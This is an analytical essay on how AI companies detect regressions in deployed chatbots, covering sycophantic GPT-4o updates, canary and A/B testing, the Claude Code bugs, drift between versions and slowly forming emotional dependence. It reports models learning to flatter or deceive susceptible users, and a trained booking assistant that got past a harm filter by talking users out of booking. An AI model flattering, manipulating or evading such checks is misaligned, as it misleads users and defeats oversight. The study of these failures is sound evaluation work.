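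Standard tests did not reveal the problem either. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on two sycophancy benchmarks and one toxicity benchmark, and the version that targeted 2% of users showed no difference. Adding ordinary safety training data, up to three quarters of the total, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather.

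The users were simulated, and the models were small ones from 2024, with at most 27 billion parameters. The descriptions of the users also contained clues to their susceptibility, though the result did not depend on describing them as gullible. The GPT-4o update confirmed the milder part of the prediction, since OpenAI added users' ratings to the reward and the model became more flattering. OpenAI's published explanation describes a general change in tone and does not mention targeting susceptible users.

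### What approval gets right

Approval often tracks usefulness. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and its spokesperson told the New York Times that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful. A model that writes broken code or misreads questions will probably get more thumbs-downs and fewer return visits, and a company that ignored these measures would miss those regressions.

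Approval metrics reward both usefulness and flattery. If five candidate versions vary independently and equally in these two traits, and a version's approval is the sum of the two, the candidate with the highest approval will on average be 0.82 standard deviations above the mean in each. Choosing that candidate makes the product both more useful and more sycophantic. OpenAI's staff described roughly this combination when they weighed GG's gains in mathematics and coding against its tone.

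OpenAI found the fault in HH and began to reverse it within four days, which limited the harm. The canary did not limit it, because the rollout went from its first stage to all users in about a day and the complaints came afterwards. HH was also unusually easy to catch, since its flattery was so extreme that people posted examples as jokes. GG flattered people less conspicuously and had been in use for about a month before Altman acknowledged the problem. A quick rollback is therefore good evidence that a company can deal with conspicuous regressions, but weak evidence that it can deal with subtle ones.

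A metric that rewards harmful changes can also penalize good ones. GPT-5, released in August 2025, validated users less, and some complained that it was colder. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A team that required return visits not to fall might reject a model because it flattered people less. OpenAI had planned to retire GPT-4o when GPT-5 came out. According to *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026), the company did not withdraw it until February 2026, when it was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy and had been involved in several lawsuits.

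### Measuring sycophancy directly

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block releases for problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when A/B tests look good. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how it carried out the first promise. The company scored replies for sycophancy on conversations resembling real ones and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of messages chosen to tempt the model into flattery, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophancy in a random sample of replies was 69% lower than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% lower for paying users.

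The A/B measurement addresses the failure of April 2025 most directly, because it made sycophancy a live metric that counts as harmful whether or not users like it. In October 2025, OpenAI extended the approach with evaluation sets for emotional reliance and mental health. OpenAI had released the April 2025 update without an announcement, whereas its *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026) is a full system card for a change to ChatGPT's default models. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that nobody outside the company had verified its fixes, and the sycophancy figures published since then are OpenAI's own.

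A sycophancy guardrail is practical for a large service because the behaviour is fairly common. If 5% of replies were sycophantic and the team would tolerate an increase of half a percentage point, a non-inferiority test would need about 23,500 graded replies per group to have an 80% chance of passing a version whose sycophancy rate had not changed. A language model could grade that many in a day.

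What such a guardrail misses depends first on how the team defines sycophancy. Many earlier tests measured only whether a model agreed with a factual claim. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and a model that answers "You did what's right for you". The answer flatters the user while contradicting what they wrote. Their grader could reliably tell explicit endorsement from explicit disagreement, but not implicit endorsement from a neutral reply, so they excluded implicit endorsements and neutral replies. For the median model, the result for general advice was therefore based on 885 of 3,027 replies.

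An average can also hide a large change among a few users. If the rate of sycophantic replies rose from 5% to 20% among 2% of users, the overall rate would rise only to 5.3%, which is within the half-point margin. With a large enough canary, the guardrail would pass the update almost every time.

Using the sycophancy score as a training reward can make it poor evidence about the model, as happened with ratings once OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on them. The model may learn to avoid what the grader marks as flattery while still telling people what they want to hear, much as the simulated booking assistant in the 2024 experiments got around its filter. Keeping a second grader with different instructions out of training would reduce this risk.

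Above all, a guardrail covers only behaviour that someone has thought to specify. OpenAI's rules for the model already mentioned sycophancy, but the company still had no release test for it.

### Expert vetoes and volunteer testers

Expert testers can object to behaviour that has no metric, and in April 2025 they were right when the A/B test was wrong. That one success is not enough to justify giving them a veto, because it is little evidence of how often they object to updates that turn out to be fine. Suppose that one update in 20 is seriously worse, and that the testers object to 80% of the bad updates and 20% of the others. Then only 17% of their objections are correct. A company that stopped for every objection would mostly be delaying good releases, and its managers would soon start overruling the testers again.

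An objection would still more than triple the probability that the update is bad, from 5% to 17%, which is a strong reason to investigate. OpenAI described its choice as one between releasing the update and withholding it based on subjective impressions, but it could also have measured the problem the testers described. The A/B test had already produced many replies from both versions, and grading a few thousand of them for flattery would have taken little time and exposed nobody else to the update.

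A few dozen expert testers cannot hold enough conversations to find rare failures. They also know they are talking to a new model and are looking for faults, so they may never see how it responds to someone who is lonely, manic or desperate for approval.

OpenAI also said that it would sometimes add an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which interested users try a model before its release and comment on it directly. The main advantage over an A/B test is that volunteers can write that the chatbot has started to call every idea brilliant, whereas a thumbs-up could mean that an answer was either helpful or flattering. Many users recognised HH's flattery as soon as it was public, so an alpha phase would probably have caught it. If the company averaged the volunteers' ratings instead of reading their comments, it would again be using a metric that rewards flattery. Volunteers are also likely to be more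 experienced and more sceptical than the average user. If 2% of users are susceptible, a random sample of 1,000 would be expected to include 20 of them, but a group of 1,000 volunteers might include far fewer.

Volunteers could also help a company learn which of its metrics rise when its product gets worse. Bing discovered such a metric by accident when a bug made its results worse and revenue went up. A company could test for this deliberately by giving paid participants a model instructed to flatter them, as Cheng and colleagues did, with consent and a full explanation afterwards. A metric that rises in such a trial should not count in favour of an update that changes the model's tone.

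## Overlapping changes and gradual drift between versions

Even when a metric reliably falls as a model gets worse, a team may not know which change made it fall. Finding that change is called attribution, and it is difficult for a language model service because so much changes at once. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes optimizations "at every major layer of our stack", including the models and the software that runs them. Users also change what they ask for.

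### Comparing before with after

The simplest way to judge an update is to compare a metric before and after its release, but this attributes the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime to the update.

Complaints about Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, increased around the launch of its GPT-5-Codex model on 15 September 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex team, 2025) attributes the complaints to several small faults and to changes in how people used the product, and reports finding no single large fault. One change was the growing share of sessions that used compaction. When a conversation nearly fills the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, Codex has the model write a summary and continue from that. The team's evaluations confirmed that performance falls as a session is compacted more times.

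Suppose Codex completes 80% of tasks in sessions without compaction and 60% in sessions with it. If the share of sessions with compaction rises from 10% to 25%, overall success falls from 78% to 75%, even though the model hasn't changed. If an update during the same period raised both success rates by one percentage point, overall success would still fall, from 78% to 76%, and a before-and-after comparison would make the update look responsible for a decline that it had slightly reduced.

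A simultaneous control group avoids this error. Comparing sessions of the same kind also helps, but it only accounts for shifts in use that someone recorded, and it can hide real damage. For example, if the new model's longer replies cause more compaction, comparing only sessions without compaction leaves out the sessions the model harmed.

### Canaries that run at the same time

Large companies test many changes at once, so one canary can distort another's results. Suppose changes A and B each go to 5% of users. If the company assigns them independently, B reaches 5% of both A's canary and A's control, so B's own effect cancels out. If the company gives both changes to the same 5%, perhaps because it always starts with the same early group, no analysis of the results can separate their effects. If it keeps the two canaries apart, all of B's users are in A's control, and a harmful B makes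 A look slightly better than it is.

Independent assignment can still miss interactions, where two changes do harm only in combination. Suppose A and B are harmless alone but together raise the failure rate by four percentage points. Since only 5% of A's canary has B, the failure rate there rises by just 0.2 points, and the same is true of B's canary. Both changes could easily pass, and the failure rate would then rise by four points for everyone. To catch this, the company needs another canary that compares a version with both changes to one with neither.

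Changes can combine in far too many ways to test them all. Engineers often control changes with feature flags, which turn a piece of code on or off for chosen users. Tibo's team removed more than 60 flags during its investigation and was removing 80 more. Sixty independent on-off flags allow 2^60 combinations, or more than a billion billion.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic had to untangle overlapping changes when it investigated complaints about Claude Code in the spring of 2026. The lower default reasoning effort, the bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and the cap on reply length were in force at different times:

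| Period in 2026 | Changes in force |
|---|---|
| 4 to 26 March | Lower default effort |
| 26 March to 7 April | Lower default effort; deletion bug in sessions that had once been idle for an hour |
| 7 to 10 April | Deletion bug |
| 10 to 16 April | None of the three |
| 16 to 20 April | Length cap |

A user who had chosen high effort and never left a session idle would have been unaffected until 16 April. Another who accepted the default and kept sessions open for days could have had trouble from early March, worse trouble from 26 March, a week without trouble in April, and then trouble again. Together, their reports "looked like broad, inconsistent degradation", in Anthropic's words. When Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April, people with long-idle sessions still had the deletion bug, so engineers could have wrongly concluded from these users' continuing complaints that the effort setting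 had not mattered.

Anthropic knew from its tests that lower effort slightly reduced intelligence but made waits much shorter, and it explained the change to users in the program. It then added notices reminding users that they could choose another level, but most stayed on medium. A team looking only at which level users chose might have concluded that they were content with medium, but their feedback led Anthropic to reverse the change. By late April the default was high for every model except Opus 4.7, which defaulted to "xhigh", a level above high.

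The deletion bug was much harder to find. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with each request, so the model can take into account why it made each edit. A cache makes repeated requests cheaper, but the stored conversation expires when a session is idle. Anthropic scheduled the deletion for the first request after an idle hour because the servers would have to process that request from scratch anyway. The bug made every later request keep only the most recent block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning for the current step disappeared. The model became forgetful and repetitive, and chose odd tools.

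The repeated deletions also prevented later requests from using the cache. Anthropic believes this explains seemingly unrelated complaints that people were reaching their usage limits too quickly.

Software settings like this can have large effects. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about three times as high on a set of puzzles when the software kept the model's earlier reasoning and used compaction. That test changed two settings at once, on a different model and task, so we can't use it to estimate how much damage the Claude Code bug did. But it makes it plausible that deleting the reasoning would noticeably harm long tasks.

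Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch the bug. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One was a server-side test of message queuing that ran only inside the company. The other, a change to how the program displayed the model's reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. They took more than a week to find the cause.

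Anthropic called idle sessions a corner case, but some people worked mainly in them. The software developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that he had 11 such sessions open, after closing dozens, and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones. An average over all sessions would understate the harm to users like him.

The length cap was an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final reply, unless the task required more. Anthropic tested it for several weeks and found no regression. The cap was meant to make the new model, Opus 4.7, less wordy, and Anthropic released both on the same day, so customers had never used Opus 4.7 in Claude Code without it. The cap also applied to two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

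Anthropic found the harm through ablation, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. It used a broader set of evaluations than before, and one of them showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A single bad result among many evaluations can be chance, but the same drop in two models is more convincing. A small evaluation would often miss a drop of that size. If the drop was three percentage points and the two prompts gave different results on 10% of problems, a paired test at the 5% level would need about 685 problems to detect it with 80% power.

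Ablation can also miss harm that two lines of a prompt each cause, because removing either line leaves the other in place and the score barely changes. But Anthropic says the length cap caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so removing each line from the full prompt was a better test than trying each line alone.

In response, Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the exact version customers use. It also said it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, continue the ablations, and restrict instructions written for one model to that model. Changes that might make the model less capable would get gradual rollouts and soak periods, in which a change is held at one stage for a while before it goes further. This suggests that Anthropic had not consistently used gradual rollouts for such changes. These measures will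 help identify which change caused a regression only if each change has its own randomly assigned control group. If two changes go to the same early users, a longer soak period will not separate their effects.

Anthropic is also improving its automated code reviewer. When it tested the reviewer on the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the deletion bug once it had all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but a test on one known bug can't show how often the reviewer would raise false alarms.

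### What complaints can establish

Anthropic says its users made it possible to find these faults, especially those who sent reports through the program or posted examples that engineers could reproduce. It began investigating in early March, but at first it could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and its own evaluations did not reproduce the problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes a more systematic analysis by Stella Laurenzo, covering 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool uses. Laurenzo found that Claude had begun to do less research before editing code and to reason less deeply. These findings fit the causes that Anthropic later identified, although Anthropic did not confirm every finding.

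A wave of complaints is much weaker evidence of a regression than a reproducible example, because people also complain after launches for other reasons. *Codex is rapidly degrading*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, mixes claims that the model had become almost unusable since its general release with reports of freezes and a possible outage. If such complaints followed nine in ten faulty releases and seven in ten sound ones, seeing them would multiply the odds of a fault by only about 1.3.

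Users can also notice a real change but misidentify it. In July 2026, soon after the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol, a user claimed that OpenAI had severely reduced the model's thinking budget since release day. *Better Call Sol The Workhorse* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Tibo that OpenAI had run experiments that changed reasoning effort, to find out why people were using up their allowances so quickly, and had reversed the changes. The statement did not include the size or direction of the changes, or the number of users affected.

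Mowshowitz also reports that Sol ran one effort level above its setting for the first few days. Correcting that error alone would therefore have looked like a reduction to anyone comparing the model with release day. Tibo announced other changes in the same statement, including faster serving software and a return of the context limit from 372,000 tokens to 272,000. Nobody outside OpenAI could have told which of these changes had made the model seem different.

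Complaints are more useful when engineers can connect each one to what happened in the system. During the 2025 investigation, Tibo and the Codex team rebuilt their feedback command so that they could trace a report to the conversation and the hardware that handled it. They were soon sorting more than 100 issues a day. When users reported replies that switched languages mid-sentence, the team traced the fault to a bug that affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team also modelled which features of a request, such as software version and hardware type, predicted whether users would return. The model and separate evaluations suggested that some older machines gave slightly worse results, and OpenAI removed those machines.

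Even this investigation missed a regression that was already in the product. Fitch, an outside developer, dates it in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* to version 0.43.0, released on 1 October 2025. After a security change, programs started by Codex could run with different environment variables (settings a program takes from its surroundings) from those in the user's own terminal. According to Fitch, the fault appeared only in release builds and certain user setups, and gave no error message. OpenAI's evaluations had covered every version from 0.40 onwards but did not detect the regression, probably because the test machines lacked the setups that triggered it. Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, 99 days after the release.

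Complaints are most informative in a randomised canary, where users do not know which version they have and general discontent should affect both groups equally. If one user in 1,000 normally complains, detecting a 50% increase takes about 78,000 users in each group, which a large service can supply. Once everyone has the new version, there is no longer a second group to compare against. Complaints also under-represent automated work. One commenter quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a person notices a drop in quality and corrects it, while an automated process may carry the error through several more tasks before anyone notices.

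### Losses that add up

If a company compares each version only with the one before it, small losses can accumulate without any version failing its test, a problem known as shifting baselines. Suppose that 10% of conversations draw a complaint, that the company tolerates a rise of up to one point per update, and that each of six updates adds half a point. With 200,000 conversations per group, all six updates will almost certainly pass a non-inferiority test. The complaint rate will by then have risen by three points to 13%, and that rise is three times what the company tolerates in a single update.

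OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a harmless but well-measured case of drift. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked OpenAI to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. A canary could have detected an increase as large as the one in "goblin" if anyone had been counting the word. When OpenAI did count it, its frequency did not seem alarming.

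The goblin habit grew stronger in GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that it was concentrated in responses using ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. These made up 2.5% of responses but contained 66.7% of goblin mentions, so the rate per response was about 78 times as high with that personality as without it ((66.7/2.5) ÷ (33.3/97.5)).

To find the cause, OpenAI compared replies from training that mentioned goblins or gremlins with replies to the same task that did not. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality favoured the replies with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets examined. OpenAI applied that reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion without those instructions, so OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred. The habit could also reinforce itself, because engineers use some of a model's replies as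 examples for further training, and OpenAI found many replies containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data for GPT-5.5.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins under GPT-5.4 fell. Even if the model had not improved, total mentions would have fallen by about 66% if former Nerdy users had begun getting goblins at the same rate as everyone else. GPT-5.5 then mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, although it never had the Nerdy option. Its training had started before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data for future models, and in the meantime added an instruction to Codex to suppress the habit.

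Mentions of goblins are unusually easy to track because a computer can search for the word. A slow decline in how carefully a model checks its work could spread between versions in the same way, but someone would first have to devise a way to measure it. We can't tell from this case how often that happens.

### Keeping a fixed reference version

Teams can guard against shifting baselines by keeping one old version as a fixed reference and comparing every candidate with both it and the current model. In the complaints example, the second update would bring the total loss to one point, exactly the margin. A non-inferiority test at the 5% level would pass that update only one time in twenty against the original, but almost always against its predecessor.

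The alternative is to tighten the margin for each update, which takes far more data. If the company would accept a total rise of one point over ten updates, the margin for each update is a tenth of a point. At that margin, a test with an 80% chance of passing an unchanged version would need about 1.1 million conversations per group instead of 11,100.

The company can replay recent conversations through a fixed reference, the current model and the candidate, so the reference does not have to serve any users. If a metric needs 23,500 graded replies from each version, adding the reference raises the total from 47,000 to 70,500. The company also has to preserve the system prompt, settings and serving software used with the old weights. If it changes the grader, it must grade the reference's replies again.

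Published figures for older models are a poor way to measure long-term drift. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, which covers new versions of Sol and Luna released under their existing names, warns that its comparison figures come from the latest versions of earlier models and so may vary. The July report on OpenAI's original GPT-5.6 models has a similar warning. Adding up the changes from one report to the next could therefore mix results from two different models with the same name.

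The reference may have faults, as the restored GPT-4o did, so it should not set the standard for everything. A new model's gains in mathematics may also offset a decline in honesty in its average score, so each quality needs its own limit. Eventually the reference will be too old to use the product's current tools, and the company will have to choose another. It should then subtract the losses it has already accepted from the losses it will tolerate in future, or the baseline will start shifting again, though more slowly.

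## Emotional dependence and other harms that build up over weeks

Keeping an old version for comparison helps only if the harm appears during the comparison. A programmer who gets broken code from a new model usually finds out within minutes, but someone who gradually stops confiding in friends may not notice for months. Harm latency is the time between a person's exposure to a changed model and when the resulting harm can be observed. If harm latency is longer than the canary window, a harmful update can pass no matter how many users are in the canary.

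### What a short window can detect

If a hypothetical harm develops in 1 in 1,000 users over 26 weeks, with the same risk every week, about 1 in 26,000 users develops it in any one week. Detecting a doubling of the rate with 80% power takes about 23.5/p users per group, where p is the share of users who develop the harm during the test under the old model. A 26-week test needs about 23,500 users per group, and a one-week canary needs about 611,000.

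The last column of this table instead assumes that the harm can begin only after four weeks with the new version and that the risk is constant from then until week 26.

| Length of canary | Users per group, constant risk | Users per group, no risk for four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 611,000 | No number is enough |
| 4 weeks | 153,000 | No number is enough |
| 8 weeks | 76,000 | 129,000 |
| 26 weeks | 23,500 | 23,500 |

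A service with 900 million weekly users would need to enrol less than 0.1% of them to reach 611,000. A very large company can therefore make up for a short window by enrolling more people, provided that the risk is constant and the company recognises every case. Enrolling more people does not help if the harm starts only after the window ends.

The team might not notice that its canary was too short to detect a harm that takes weeks to develop. Most people in the canary have used the old version for months, and that earlier use will cause a few of them, and a similar number in the control group, to develop the harm during the canary week. The team would see similar counts in both groups and might conclude that the new version was no worse, even though the old version caused all of the cases.

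### Measuring dependence

Emotional dependence on a chatbot is the most studied harm of this kind. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) measures it with a questionnaire, scored from 1 to 5, about how much people feel they need the chatbot and how distressed they are without it. Companies can also look for it in conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a classification of "emotional reliance" that covers signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

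OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. It also estimated that 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These groups overlap. Of 900 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.35 million people.

These figures estimate how many people in difficulty use ChatGPT, not how many it has harmed. OpenAI warned that the estimates might change materially as its methods improved, because finding most of the rare cases means accepting some false alarms. Even clinicians who judged the model's replies in such conversations agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

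If 0.15% of users show emotional attachment to the model, a reliable classifier could detect a doubling of that rate with about 15,700 users per group and a 10% rise with about 1.1 million. A large company could collect either sample in a week, but most of the attachment it measured would have formed under earlier versions of the model.

### What month-long trials found

In the best-known trial, Fang and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to GPT-4o in ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with harmful consequences.

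The first version of the paper reported that people in the voice groups ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people in the text group who had spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. But the voices made people talk for longer (5.6 and 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text), so adjusting for time weakened the protection against bias that random assignment provides. The revised paper reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. In both versions, people who chose to use the chatbot more ended the month lonelier and more dependent, and spent less time with others, even after adjustment for how they had started. Because every participant used a chatbot, the trial cannot show what would have happened without one.

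*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in the same trial said at the start and end whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those assigned personal topics, the preference for AI rose by 11.6% and the preference for humans fell by 10.3%. With open-ended topics, the changes were 9.5% and 5.4%, and with non-personal topics there was little change. The personal-topic group had spent only about two hours and twenty minutes talking to the model, though stated preferences may not match what people do.

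In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to Llama 3.1 70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of the model, from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking, by adding or subtracting a pattern in its internal activations.

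In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. The researchers' fitted trend implies an average gap of about 10 points in the first week and 5 in the last, so a one-week canary would have overstated the relationship-seeking versions' lasting advantage by about a factor of two.

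Attachment, by contrast, increased. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when their conversations ended. These ratings rose in every group, by about 2 points a week on average, and they rose faster with relationship-seeking models. Most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. This is a problem for canary design because an ordinary canary never takes the chatbot away.

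Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the model more while liking it less, which they regard as a possible early sign of dependency. They estimated one additional case for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. Yet relationship-seeking models had no discernible effect on emotional or social health after four weeks. There is therefore much stronger evidence that attachment can grow within a month than that a month of attachment causes harm.

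### Taking the chatbot away

Many people have now used chatbots for years, so a trial that adds another month of use can reveal little about the effects of the earlier years. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, assigned at random. A browser extension blocked the common services. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

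Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. Two weeks after people could use AI again, the difference was 0.16. The two-week group also reported seeing more people in person, and some members said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from ChatGPT. The researchers found no significant effect on mood or general wellbeing.

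The reduction in loneliness was larger for people who had had their accounts longer, but it was unrelated to how much time they spent with AI each day. That would make sense if the effect built up over months of use, although early adopters may also differ from other users. Participants knew which group they were in, and 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. I would not rely much on the exact numbers, but the two-week break would be easy to test again.

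Detecting an effect of about this size, 0.10 standard deviations, takes only about 1,570 people per group by the formula for averages. The difference between two versions of the same chatbot will probably be much smaller than the difference between using ChatGPT and using no AI, but detecting even a difference of 0.02 takes only about 39,000 people per group. A large company could survey that many users if it was willing to wait for their answers.

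### Repeated exposure that did little

Effects do not always build up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

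Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question about a $1,500 monthly payment, the shift was about 1 percentage point, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7. A single openly persuasive conversation moved opinion by 21 points. Weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the covert effect.

One reason is that the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten participants in the covert group never encountered it. But low exposure does not fully explain the result, because the third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest openings, and their opinions moved no further. Reading a few sentences about economic policy is also very different from confiding in a chatbot every day, so the result is better evidence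 against slow political persuasion than against slow emotional dependence.

The covert instruction did not significantly change how many messages people sent or how much they trusted the chatbot, but in the final survey they rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A usage metric would have missed eight weeks of deliberate manipulation that the survey detected. However, Velez and colleagues paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, which would have partly hidden any drop in use.

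There is also evidence of benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which companion chatbots temporarily relieved loneliness, and a six-week study in which a wellness chatbot improved students' wellbeing. A team that assumed every increase in emotional use was harmful would reject some good updates.

### Lonely people and heavy use

Heavy chatbot users tend to be lonelier, which could be because chatbots make people lonely or because lonely people use chatbots more. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites a finding that people with smaller offline social networks were more likely to use a chatbot mainly for companionship. Both explanations may be true. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes research suggesting that people often turn to companion chatbots because they are lonely, and that continued use can then deepen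 their isolation.

A year of follow-up did not settle whether heavy chatbot use lowers wellbeing. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who stayed heavily engaged had lower wellbeing and spent less time with others in person. But the second survey measured chatbot use, time with others and wellbeing together, so it cannot establish which changed first. Heavy use in the first survey had no significant direct association with wellbeing a year later.

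Random assignment solves this problem for a company comparing two versions, because it puts similar numbers of lonely people in each group. The problem returns if the company later looks only at people who are still active. Suppose each version starts with 10,000 users, 1,000 of whom are lonely. After six months the old version has kept half of its lonely users and half of the others, so 500 of its 5,000 remaining users are lonely, or 10%. The new version has also kept half of the others but 80% of its lonely users, so 800 of its 5,300 remaining users are lonely, or 15%. The new version appears to cause loneliness, even though it has made nobody lonelier. The company can avoid this error by surveying everyone it assigned, including people who have left.

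### Why dependence looks like success

In usage data, a person who opens a chatbot every day because it is useful looks the same as one who cannot bear to be without it. Suppose people open a chatbot on three days a week on average, with a standard deviation of two days. An update gradually makes 2% of users dependent, and they start opening it every day. The average rises to 3.08 days, an increase that a test can detect with about 9,800 users per group. The company would see a small but statistically significant improvement in retention.

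A longer comparison would only make the update look better. After a week, users might not yet have become emotionally dependent on the model and retention would be unchanged, but after six months their dependence would have raised retention.

The trials give some reason to expect this pattern. In the Character.AI study, a one-standard-deviation increase in the intensity of early use nearly doubled the odds of still using chatbots a year later. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that people given a sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their real social interactions. When people could choose among sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 also brought people back more often.

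Retention can also stay the same whether or not a safeguard is working. In a post on sensitive conversations, OpenAI described "safety summaries", which are meant to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. In its internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between replies produced with and without the summaries. If an update broke that feature, ratings would probably not change.

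### The state lawsuits

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI. Their central allegation is that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). According to *OpenAI sued by eight states over ChatGPT youth safety and mental health* (2026), a report in The News International, the states also allege that ChatGPT fosters emotional dependence. Arizona alleges that it sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents or friends what they have told it. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states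 over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026).

The Florida Attorney General had already sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June, alleging among other things that ChatGPT causes behavioural addiction. New York and California are leading a separate multistate investigation that covers user engagement, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users*.

OpenAI responded to the eight suits by saying it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would continue to add safeguards. It pointed to parental controls, break reminders and ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger protections that it introduced in August. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the allegations may concern events before August. The states reply that it is far from clear whether the current version is any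 less dangerous.

Whatever the courts decide, lawsuits are a very late source of information about a release. By October 2026, OpenAI had long since replaced many of the versions people had used. The alleged harm can also build up over many conversations. Shi and colleagues cite Senate testimony from the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of talking to ChatGPT. The family described replies that increasingly presented the chatbot as the one who knew him best. A grader that marks one reply at a time could easily miss this change.

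### Holdbacks

The most direct way to measure a slow effect is a holdback, a randomly chosen group of users whom the company keeps on the old version for months after everyone else gets the new one. For the hypothetical harm that affects 1 in 1,000 people over 26 weeks, comparing a holdback of 23,500 users with an equal number on the new version would be enough to detect a doubling of the rate.

A holdback requires the model version to be the only systematic difference between the groups. This condition fails if the company updates the old version's system prompt, or if people in the holdback use the new version through another account. It also fails if the company moves users out of the holdback when they complain, because the people who remain are unusually content with the old version.

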